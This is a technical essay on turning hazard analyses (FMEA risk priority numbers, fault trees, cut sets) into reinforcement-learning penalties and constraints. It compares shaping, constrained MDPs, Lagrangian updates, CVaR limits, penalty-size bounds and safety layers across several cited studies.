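*Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Brennan, 2017) describes the usual scales from 1 to 10. Severity ($S$) is 10 when the failure puts safety at risk and 1 when it has little or no effect. Occurrence ($O$) is 10 for a failure rate of 1 in 2 and 1 for a rate of 1 in a million. Detection ($D$) is 10 when nothing would reveal the problem in time and 1 or 2 when existing checks will almost certainly find it. Teams use the product of the three scores to decide which failure modes to work on first.

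As a penalty weight, the RPN has a serious flaw. Brennan lists nine combinations of scores that all produce an RPN of 150, with severities from 3 to 10. On an airliner, Brennan suggests, a seat that doesn't recline properly might have a severity of 3, and an oxygen mask that doesn't deploy when the cabin loses pressure a severity of 10. With two of the nine combinations, the comparison could look like this:

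| | Seat doesn't recline | Oxygen mask doesn't deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 5 (1 in 400) | 3 (1 in 4,000) |
| Detection | 10 | 5 |
| RPN | 150 | 150 |

An agent that loses 150 points for either failure has no reason to prefer a stuck seat to a passenger without oxygen.

The scores are also ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. On the occurrence scale that Brennan reproduces, going from 1 to 2 makes a failure 50 times as frequent, and going from 6 to 7 doubles the frequency. The RPN only doubles in the first case and rises by a sixth in the second. Brennan also shows that the same design change can move equal RPNs in opposite directions. Two failure modes with scores of (9, 1, 9) and (9, 3, 3) both have an RPN of 81. If a change lowers severity and detection by one point each and raises occurrence by one, the first RPN rises to 128 and the second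 falls to 64. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method easy to apply but technically flawed.

In reinforcement learning, using the RPN as a penalty can also count occurrence twice. For example, two faults might cause the same injury, both with a severity of 10 and a detection score of 5. One occurs in 1 trip in 400 (an occurrence score of 5) and the other in 1 trip in 20,000 (a score of 2), so their RPNs are 250 and 100. If the simulator injects each fault at its real rate, the agent already encounters the common fault 50 times as often as the rare one. With the RPNs as penalties, the agent also loses 250 points when the common fault causes the injury and only 100 when the rare one does, so the expected losses differ by a factor of 125 instead of 50.

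If the simulator instead injects both faults equally often, the designer needs to account for their real frequencies. The correct ratio is then 50 to 1, but the occurrence scores give 2.5 to 1.

The detection score is also misleading. It usually measures how hard it is for inspectors to find a fault before the product reaches its user. If a factory improves its inspections, the score falls, and so would the penalty, although an accident in service is as bad as before. A factory inspection also gives the agent nothing to observe.

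Some proposed replacements for the RPN are easier to use in a reward than others. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failure modes without converting qualitative scales into arbitrary numbers. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, the current handbook for the car industry has users look up the three ratings together in a table, so that multiplication can't hide a high severity. Both approaches can help a designer choose which faults to simulate, but the designer would still have to turn the ranking into a penalty to use it in a reward.

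Expected cost is a closer match. Brennan traces the idea to Gilchrist, who proposed it in 1993, and to Kmenta, who in 2001 extended it to whole failure scenarios, each running from a cause to its final effect:

$$\text{Total expected cost} = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $c_i$ is its cost. Kmenta treats detection as part of the probability, so it needs no separate score. A simulator does the same when it generates each scenario at some rate and includes any checks that might catch the fault. The reward then only has to subtract $c_i$ when the effect occurs. Someone still has to assign a cost to an injury, but that cost no longer depends on how common the cause is.

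### A fault tree for a tank

An FMEA assesses failure modes one at a time. With 40 failure modes there are 780 possible pairs, and in most of them the two failures are no worse together than apart. A fault tree shows which combinations lead to the hazard.

Take a constructed example, with invented figures. A tank overflows if its inlet valve sticks open ($V$) and either the level sensor ($L$) or the automatic shutoff ($F$) fails. In symbols,

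$$\text{overflow} = V \wedge (L \vee F) = (V \wedge L) \vee (V \wedge F)$$

The two minimal cut sets are therefore $\{V, L\}$ and $\{V, F\}$. The tank also overflows if all three parts fail, but that set isn't minimal, because removing either $L$ or $F$ leaves a set that still causes an overflow.

Suppose the valve fails at a rate of 0.02 per year, the sensor at 0.05 and the shutoff at 0.01. When rates are this low, the probability of failing within a year is almost the same number. If failures are independent and nobody repairs anything during the year,

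$$P(\text{overflow}) \approx (0.02 \times 0.05) + (0.02 \times 0.01) - (0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.01) = 0.00119$$

The last term subtracts the case in which all three parts fail, because both cut sets include it. The result is about one overflow in 840 years, and the cut set with the level sensor accounts for most of the risk.

The fault tree does not represent the order of the failures. If the valve sticks first and the shutoff works, staff can repair the valve, and a sensor failure a month later is harmless. Grimstad and Morozov describe dynamic fault trees, which have extra gates for sequences and spare parts. A simulator that runs day by day handles order without these gates.

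Suppose an agent decides each day whether to keep the tank in service or stop production to test all three parts and repair any that have failed. The designer could use the fault tree in at least three ways.

The reward can penalize the fault tree's top event, so that the agent loses, say, 1,000 points when the tank overflows. This targets only the outcome that people care about, but the agent rarely experiences an overflow. Without repairs, the tank overflows once in 840 years, or about once in 307,000 daily steps. The penalty may also arrive long after the mistake. If the sensor fails in March and the valve sticks 240 days later, a discount factor of 0.99 per day reduces the penalty to about 90 points for a decision made in March.

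**Penalties on cut sets.** The top event occurs whenever a cut set is completed, so penalizing each completed cut set adds almost nothing to a penalty on the top event. The only difference is that the agent is penalized twice if all three parts fail. This hardly matters for the tank, but it can in larger trees. Teikari's water supply has two pumps with four basic events each. Two failures in each pump would complete four cut sets at once, and the agent would be penalized four times for one loss of water.

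Designers might therefore penalize partly completed cut sets, for instance by deducting 500 points whenever any of the three parts fails. This gives the agent a much earlier signal but changes the objective. Without repairs, the expected penalty for single failures is 0.08 × 500 = 40 points a year, compared with 1.19 points for overflows. The agent will give up far more production to prevent single failures than the overflow penalty could justify. This may be sensible if the plant's rules require working backups at all times, but that is a new safety rule, which the designer should adopt deliberately.

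**A potential based on how nearly complete a cut set is** also gives the agent an early signal without changing the objective.

### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step:

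$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For the tank, the potential could be 0 when everything works, −500 when the most complete cut set has one of its two failures, and −1,000 when a cut set is complete. If the sensor fails, the agent immediately loses 0.99 × 500 = 495 points. The next table shows what happens afterwards if nothing else breaks.

| Shaping reward | Agent repairs the sensor at once | Agent never repairs it |
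|---|---|---|
| Step when the sensor fails | −495 | −495 |
| Next step | +500 | +5 |
| Each later step | 0 | +5 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 0 |

The agent that repairs the sensor gets its points back immediately, while the one that ignores it gets them back gradually, because staying at a potential of −500 earns 0.99 × (−500) + 500 = 5 points per step. The discounted total is exactly zero in both cases.

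The reason is that the sum *telescopes*, meaning that each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Over $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change the potential of the state it starts in. If the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. So over a long run, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state.

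If an overflow ends the episode early at a potential of −1,000, the agent never regains the points it lost as the potential fell, and the shaping term becomes a real penalty. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The agent then gains points from the shaping term when the tank overflows, but these only offset the points it lost earlier.

Potential-based shaping can therefore make learning faster but can't add a preference for safety. If the original reward has no penalty for an overflow, or one too small to justify a day's lost production, the best policy is to leave the sensor broken, with or without shaping. A well-chosen potential would only help the agent find that policy sooner. The original reward has to include a large enough penalty for overflows, or the training problem has to include a limit on them.

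### Shaping in RECREG

Even the gain in speed isn't certain. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested two potentials that resemble the tank's but come from formal safety rules instead of a fault tree. RECREG trains one policy for the task and a second only to avoid violations. The second takes over whenever the first chooses an action that appears too risky. An automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule, much as a cut set shows how many parts have failed.

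Goodall and Belardinelli train the safety policy with a cost of 1 for a violation and apply no discount before it occurs. A violation therefore counts the same whether it comes after 10 steps or 1,000. This would solve the tank problem, in which a sensor failure in March leads to an overflow in November.

They added each potential to this cost. *Automated shaping* gives a higher value to automaton states that are closer to a violation, so the agent is penalized for approaching one. *Cycle-based shaping* counts the steps on the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, which encourages the agent to return to normal quickly. In the tank example, the first resembles counting the failures that still separate the tank from an overflow, and the second counting the repairs needed to get everything working. These counts don't always change together. With only the sensor broken, the tank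 is one failure from an overflow and one repair from normal. If the shutoff has failed too, the tank is still one failure from an overflow but two repairs from normal.

The test used a 15-by-15 grid and a rule whose automaton has 22 states. (The paper's text names the second of three rules for this grid, but its list of environments gives 22 states to the third.) With RECREG, automated shaping made learning slightly less stable and the final policy worse, while cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and led to the best policy.

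The difference was larger in a simpler method that sums reward and cost with a fixed weight. With this method, automated shaping led the agent to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping improved both safety and task performance.

In theory, a potential should not affect which policy is best, so the poor results probably reflect how the agents learned within a limited amount of training. The theory also doesn't cover cycle-based shaping, which assigns an infinite potential to states where the rule is already broken, because infinite terms don't cancel. Goodall and Belardinelli report these results as learning curves from a single small grid. The results are a reason to test a cut-set potential before relying on it, but they don't show which kind of potential would work best in a plant.

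Another part of the same experiment may be just as useful for rare failures. After each step, the program worked out what the agent would have learned if the automaton had been in a different state. Without these *counterfactual experiences*, both methods learned slowly, and RECREG's safety suffered. A designer could similarly reuse an ordinary day at the tank as a day when the level sensor had an undetected fault. This works only for failures that don't change what happens that day. A stuck valve changes the flow into the tank, so the simulator would have to run the day again.

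### Learned maintenance policies

Grimstad and Morozov propose a reward based directly on cut sets, but it trains an agent to analyse a fault tree rather than run a plant. The agent deletes parts of the diagram. If a valid cut set remains, the reward is the number of nodes in the original diagram minus the number in the cut set. Otherwise, the agent loses points. The agent would get the same reward for either of the tank's two cut sets, although one is five times as probable as the other.

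The closest work on running a system comes from maintenance planning, where the agent can prevent failures, so it makes sense to penalize them directly. Saleh and Chiachio (2022), in *Increasing the dependability of critical safety systems through Reinforcement learning*, simulated a safety-critical system with five components, each of which can be normal, degraded, critical or failed. They modelled it as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state. They chose a Petri net partly because fault trees and FMECA usually assume that a component either works or doesn't, and that nobody repairs it. Whenever a component's condition changes, the agent decides which worn components to repair.

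The reward consists entirely of money:

- Repairing a degraded component costs $900 to $2,000, and a critical one $1,400 to $3,000.
- Repairing a failed component costs $1 million to $2 million.
- Each repair visit adds $3,000 for equipment hire, which components can share if they undergo repair together.
- Downtime costs $5,000 a year, or about $137 for the ten days that a failed component takes to repair.

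Saleh and Chiachio set a high penalty for a failed component to represent the catastrophic consequences of a system failure. They assumed all their figures and took none from the severity column of an FMEA. Their reward still resembles the expected-cost approach, because the simulator determines how often components fail and the reward contains only the penalty.

Hao, Di Maio and Zio (2023), in *A Sequential Decision Problem Formulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning Solution*, came closer to using a formal analysis. They trained an agent to schedule maintenance for the control system of ALFRED, a design for a lead-cooled nuclear reactor. The simplified system has four sensors and three actuators. Each day the agent receives an estimate of how long each component will last and chooses whether to service one. Its reward is

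$$r_t = G_t - W_t - X_t$$

where $G_t$ is revenue from electricity, $W_t$ is the cost of a shutdown and $X_t$ is the cost of maintenance.

Hao and colleagues built the analysis into the simulator. They used a success tree, which is similar to a fault tree but traces how a system achieves its goals instead of how it fails. They combined it with a table of weights, which give the probability that a failed component pushes a variable such as steam pressure outside its safe range. If that happens, the plant has a severe shutdown, which costs €1.2 million a day. Otherwise it has a safe shutdown, which costs €720,000 a day. The analysis therefore determines when the higher cost applies, but not the amount.

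They trained one agent with this reliability model and one without it. Both began by imitating a simple rule that services each component when it has an estimated 35 days left. The table shows averages from 100 simulated runs of five years each.

| | Simple rule | Agent without the model | Agent with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (billion euros) | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Severe shutdowns per run | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
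| Safe shutdowns per run | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The reliability model most clearly affected which components the agent protected. Without it, the agent serviced the thermal power sensor when the sensor had about 29 days left, much as it did the other components. With the model, it serviced the sensor with about 53 days left. This sensor has a weight of 0.98, so its failure almost always causes a severe shutdown. The agent also serviced the steam pressure sensor and the control rods earlier, and these have the next-highest weights. The reward formula was the same in both cases, so a reliability model can change what an agent learns without a new reward term.

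The evidence that this made the plant safer is weaker. An average of 0.03 severe shutdowns per run over 100 runs is only three events, and 0.01 is one. The published failure rates also don't fit the results. They imply about 0.2 failures in five years across all seven components, but a policy of waiting for parts to break averaged 38. The simulation apparently used much higher rates than the paper lists.

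Neither maintenance study tests combinations of failures like the ones in the tank example. Saleh and Chiachio assume that any failed component can make the system fail, and Hao and colleagues leave out backup components, so any failure shuts the reactor down. In fault-tree terms, every minimal cut set in both studies has only one event.

Hao and colleagues also plotted the probability that the system fails over time. It was lowest under the simple rule and slightly higher under both trained agents, although they had started by copying that rule. The agents let components run longer on average before servicing them, and scheduled the work for days when it would cost the least revenue.

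## Should a hazard be a penalty or a limit, and how large must it be?

The reactor agents trained by Hao and colleagues could trade a little safety for revenue because an agent trained with a penalty term will accept a hazard whenever the task reward outweighs the penalty. A designer who doesn't want to allow that trade can instead set a limit on the hazard or rank avoiding it above every other objective.

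### Penalties, limits and rankings

Let $r_t$ be the task reward at step $t$, and let $c_t$ be a cost signal that equals 1 when the hazard's predicate is true and 0 otherwise. With a weighted penalty, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; E\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,(r_t - w\,c_t)\right]$$

The designer chooses $w$, the exchange rate between hazards and task reward. How often the hazard occurs then depends on how much task reward the agent can gain by accepting it at that rate.

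A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Here the designer chooses $d$, the amount of hazard that is acceptable on average, and the training algorithm has to find the exchange rate.

A strict ordering uses no exchange rate. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected number of times that hazard $i$ occurs, with hazard 1 the most severe, then

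$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

where $\Pi_0$ contains every policy. Training first keeps only the policies that minimise the worst hazard, then picks from those the ones that minimise the next, and so on. Task reward only decides between the policies that remain at the end.

The hasty lift controller gains a point per trip over the careful one but closes the door on somebody once in 10,000 trips. It therefore scores higher than the careful controller with any penalty weight below 10,000 and lower with any weight above. Suppose the building's owner would accept one such event in 20,000 trips. No weight makes a policy with that rate the single best one, but a CMDP with that limit does. Its best policy is to be hasty on a random half of the trips, though a safety engineer might not approve a controller that hurries at random. A strict ordering always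 selects the careful policy, however much time the hasty one saves.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid. It also reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

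Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits provide more accountability than penalties. An auditor can check a limit, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 1,000 to 500 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like ordinary tuning. A reviewer can't infer how much harm was meant to be allowed from a weight chosen by trial and error, such as the 30-point penalty in the sepsis study discussed later. Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold. Their experiments cover classification and network compression, not reinforcement learning.

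Strict ordering can also stop the system from doing its job. Suppose the platform screen door's obstacle sensor misses a person once in a million times. An agent that ranks avoiding "the door closes on a person" first can reduce that risk to zero by never closing the door, so the train never leaves. To prevent this, the designer has to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, which turns the top hazard back into a limit.

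Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, approximate a ranking within a single reward. The penalty for each worse kind of behaviour is a fixed multiple of the penalty for the one before. The multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid something worse. With a step penalty of 0.1, as in their example, and a multiplier of 50, the hierarchy is as follows.

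| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Step through a bad region | −5 |
| Step through a worst region, or a bad ending | −250 |
| Worst ending | −12,500 |

The theory assumes a deterministic environment. If outcomes are random, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst ending has an expected penalty of 1.25, so the agent would accept that risk to avoid one guaranteed step through a bad region.

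Numerical precision also limits how many levels the hierarchy can have. Two more levels would raise the largest penalty to about 31 million. At that size, consecutive values in the 32-bit floating-point format common in neural networks are 2 apart, so adding an ordinary step's 0.1 has no effect.

### How a Lagrangian method sets the weight

Most algorithms for CMDPs still train the agent on a weighted sum, but they change the weight as training goes on. The weight, $\lambda$, is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of experience, the program compares the measured cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit:

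$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the weight changes. At $\eta = 0$, the method is an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight.

To illustrate training with invented figures, suppose a simulated lift door may touch passengers at most twice per 100 trips, the step size is 0.5 and the weight starts at zero.

| Batch | Contacts per 100 trips | Above or below the limit | New weight |
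|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 6.5 |

In batch 5 the door is more cautious than the limit requires, because the weight still reflects the excess from the first three batches. As the weight falls, contacts may rise above the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe these swings as a control problem. The standard update is integral control, since it responds to the accumulated error. To damp the swings, Stooke and colleagues add terms for the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a controller that also estimates disturbances, and shows that both earlier updates have the form of special cases of it. Swings matter most if the agent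 trains on real equipment, where every overshoot is an actual violation.

A limit can also reveal a conflict that a fixed penalty would hide. Ramirez and colleagues note that when a multiplier never stops growing, it often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. In Thomas's example of a fire on a moving train, if there were strict limits on both opening the doors and keeping them shut, both multipliers would keep rising, and the designer would at least know that something was wrong.

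When the limit is zero, however, the multiplier can never decrease, because the measured cost can't be negative. The method then amounts to a penalty that starts small and rises until violations stop or training ends.

### Averages and worst cases

A CMDP limits an average, whereas STPA is based on the worst case, so a policy can meet the CMDP's limit and still be unacceptable under STPA.

Suppose the cost signal measures how hard a door presses on passengers, and the limit is an average of 1 unit per episode. A policy that presses with 1 unit in every episode meets this limit, and so does one that doesn't press on passengers at all in 999 episodes and then presses with 1,000 units in the next.

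| | Gentle policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |
| Worst episode | 1 | 1,000 |

Both policies meet the limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to stay in its lane. Doing so only on average could be catastrophic.

One response is to limit the *tail risk*, usually with a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For total cost $X$ and a level $\alpha$ such as 0.99,

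$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\nu}\left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[\max(0,\, X-\nu)\big]\right)$$

CVaR, shown in the middle row of the table, is the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. A CVaR limit of 1 rules out the erratic policy. But if the same 1,000-unit event happened once in 100,000 episodes, the policy's CVaR would be exactly 1 and it would pass. CVaR gives more weight to the tail than a plain average does, but a CVaR limit can still allow a severe hazard if it is rare enough.

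Sootla and colleagues instead require every episode to stay within its limit, with probability one. They give the agent a safety budget and add the amount left, $z_t$, to the state:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The agent can learn to act more carefully as the budget runs down. Once the budget is negative, the ordinary reward gives way to a penalty. In theory the penalty is infinite, but in practice it is a large number that the designer chooses, so the question of size returns.

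A budget suits harm that accumulates, such as wear or radiation exposure. It gives less warning of a hazard that must never happen, because the budget starts at zero and stays there until the first violation, by which time somebody may have been hurt.

A limit can also apply to each state separately. The single multiplier $\lambda$ then becomes a function $\lambda(s)$, usually a neural network. A separate limit for each state is closer to the wording of a UCA, which always includes a context. Good behaviour when a doorway is empty can no longer compensate for bad behaviour when it is crowded. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of automated driving, classifies states by the value of $\lambda(s)$. A state is safe if the value is zero and on the boundary if it is finite and positive. If the value is infinite, no action can satisfy the constraint. The program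 treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite.

Making a multiplier or limit vary by state may not always be worth the extra detail. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that its multiplier should in theory depend on both state and action, but reports that a single number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. A per-state limit on expected future cost also still averages over everything that could happen after that state.

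### A bound on the penalty

If a designer does use a penalty, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a size that is large enough in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. (This is Garrett Thomas, not the Thomas who formalised unsafe control actions.) In their example, a car is driving towards a pedestrian too fast to stop. The car hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent a collision, so they call its state *irrecoverable*. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

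They assume that at most $H$ steps pass between an unsafe action and the violation. After the violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives $-C$ at every step for ever. At best, an unsafe action therefore earns the maximum reward for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for the rest of time:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward for ever, which is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is large enough if the best unsafe outcome is below the worst safe one. Rearranging gives

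$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

A program can end the episode at the violation and apply the whole penalty at once, as a single charge of $C/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the minimum values are:

| Steps before the violation ($H$) | Penalty per step, for ever | Single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

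In the first row, an agent that earns 1 point per step for ten steps collects 9.56 points after discounting. A penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later is discounted to about the same amount, so it cancels the gain. The penalty has to grow with $H$ because the agent has more time to collect rewards and discounting shrinks the penalty more. A hazard analysis could help estimate $H$, since loss scenarios often describe what happens between the unsafe control action and the hazard.

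The required penalty also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead, for instance because passengers lose time at every step, the penalty for $H = 10$ rises from 10.6 to about 111. The agent can now gain by ending the episode, so the penalty has to outweigh everything it would have lost by continuing.

The bound assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that an unsafe action always leads to the violation. It also assumes that the designer knows which states are violations and what range the rewards cover. The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, which training may not find.

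Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, hitting its head on the ground. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, so it can encounter many of the penalties in its predictions instead of in the simulator. Over five runs per method, it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations.

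They also sketch a version for random environments, without experiments. A safe action may lead to the hazard with a probability of up to $p$, and an unsafe one leads to it within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition is

$$C > \frac{1 - q\gamma^{H}}{q\gamma^{H} - p}$$

This only works if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But they also state that $q$ can't exceed $p$, in which case no penalty is large enough. The formula makes sense only if safe and unsafe actions have clearly different risks. Suppose safe actions have a risk of at most 1% and unsafe ones a risk of at least 5% within ten steps. The single penalty is then about 2,700, compared with 10.6 when the violation is certain.

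### When the hazard is rare

The required penalty grows as the hazard becomes less likely. If a shortcut gains 1 point, like the hasty lift, and causes the hazard once in 10,000 tries, the penalty must be above 10,000. Working backward from an existing reward gives the hazard rate below which a shortcut still raises the expected reward. The crash-tolerance test for driving rewards, discussed later, is based on this calculation.

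A penalty of 20,000 is therefore large enough in theory. It gives the shortcut an average value of −1, so the best policy avoids it. But an agent that tries the shortcut 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the hazard, in which case it will estimate the shortcut's value as +1. If the hazard occurs once in those tries, the measured average drops to −19. The agent would need roughly 160,000 tries to estimate the true value to within about half a point.

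A cost limit has the same problem. If the limit is one event in 20,000 trips and each batch contains 1,000 trips, most batches contain no events. The Lagrangian update then lowers the weight after nearly every batch, even though the policy may be well over the limit.

As with the light curtain's faults, the simulator can produce the hazard more often if the designer knows its cause. With a rate of 1 in 100 and a penalty of 200, the shortcut's average value is still −1, but about 1,600 tries give the same accuracy. The designer needs the real rate to calculate the smaller penalty. A fault tree with good failure data might provide that rate, but a risk priority number could not.

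### The smallest sufficient penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that is always enough. They consider undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. In their simplest example, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the unsafe state is one step away while the goal is two. Without an extra penalty, the agent chooses the unsafe state because it is closer. The goal is the better choice only if the total penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

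Their general formula, which they call the *Minmax penalty*, is

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

$D$ is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. $K$ is the *controllability*, a measure of how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, the probability of ending safely differs most in some state, and $K$ is the smallest of these maximum differences. Roughly, a risky policy can earn at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ more than a safe one before the end. The penalty has to outweigh that gain even if the risky policy is only slightly more dangerous. For a one-step shortcut that gains 1 point and raises the risk by 1 in 10,000, the formula gives −10,000, which matches the earlier result.

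Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty larger than the formula's value makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, for every task with rewards in a given range. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the policy unsafe, which is too strong. A particular task may need a much smaller penalty, or none if the safe route is also the most rewarding one.

The formula can also fail to give a finite answer. If two lift policies are equally safe and differ only in how they treat an empty doorway, $K$ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

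In practice, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty, without calculating $D$ or $K$. Each time it enters an unsafe state, the penalty can lower its value estimates, which increases the next penalty. In a more random environment the agent has more accidents, so the penalty grows further.

In a small grid with a lava square, this learned penalty gave a good balance between a low failure rate and fast learning. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, and any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared the learned penalty with an unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones that had a cost limit of zero. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures but earned less task reward. All three alternatives took short, risky routes and kept colliding. The results are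 averages over ten runs.

The method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. In an example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, breaking a vase and hitting a baby would both receive the full penalty. They suggest that future work scale the penalty by severity. The method also applies only to hazards that end the episode, so it couldn't handle a train door that opens late.

### When the penalty is too large

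In theory, a larger penalty is always at least as safe as a smaller one, but it can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this in the lava grid. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ at different values, the larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent took longer to learn the task.

A large penalty can make an agent too cautious, partly because of exploration. During training the agent takes some actions at random, so being near a hazard is dangerous even if its intended action is safe. If each step near the hazard carries a 1% chance that a random action will cause it, a penalty of 10,000 points works out to an expected 100 points per step. The agent learns to stay well away, even though it could pass safely once training ends and the random actions stop. A door controller might learn to leave the door open long after the last passenger has boarded.

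Large penalties also make the value estimates less precise. The network has to represent values from about −10,000 to a few points above zero, so a small relative error can be larger than the difference between a good action and a mediocre one. Some training code rescales rewards to avoid large numbers, but dividing everything by 10,000 turns a 1-point gain into 0.0001, which may have little effect on training. Other code clips each reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, which makes the penalty far smaller than the designer intended.

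### Two penalty weights and a safety layer

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared penalties and limits with a method that checks every action. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. Both target paths deliberately go outside the safe area, so the agent can't follow them exactly without a violation.

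The PS2-RL method first trains a backup policy that brings the vehicle back to a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. It then adds a layer to the main policy. At each step, the layer simulates the backup policy and, if necessary, changes the chosen action to the nearest one that keeps a safe recovery possible.

The penalty agents lost either 1 or 1,000 points for every step outside the safe area. Two constrained algorithms, a Lagrangian one and constrained policy optimization (CPO), had a cost limit of zero. CPO builds the limit into each policy update. Yun and colleagues trained every method ten times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if it has no violations. The tracking errors are averages over the middle half of the ten runs.

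| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian, limit 0 | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO, limit 0 | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

A penalty of 1 failed in the lane task because it was smaller than the reward lost by straying from the path. At its widest point, the path is 0.7 metres outside the lane. Under the reward formula, an agent that stays at the edge of the lane there loses about 7.6 points per step for being off the path, while one that leaves the lane loses only 1 point. A penalty of 1,000 made leaving the lane the worse choice, but the agent's sideways error was about twice that of PS2-RL. Yun and colleagues didn't test any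 penalties in between, so their results don't rule out that a penalty of, say, 20 would have been both safe and accurate.

The constrained algorithms did worse on safety than the large fixed penalty. The zero limit may be partly responsible, because it means the Lagrangian weight can only rise, and the weight may not have risen far enough before training ended. Results also varied greatly between runs, and in both tasks each constrained algorithm produced at least one agent with no safe episodes.

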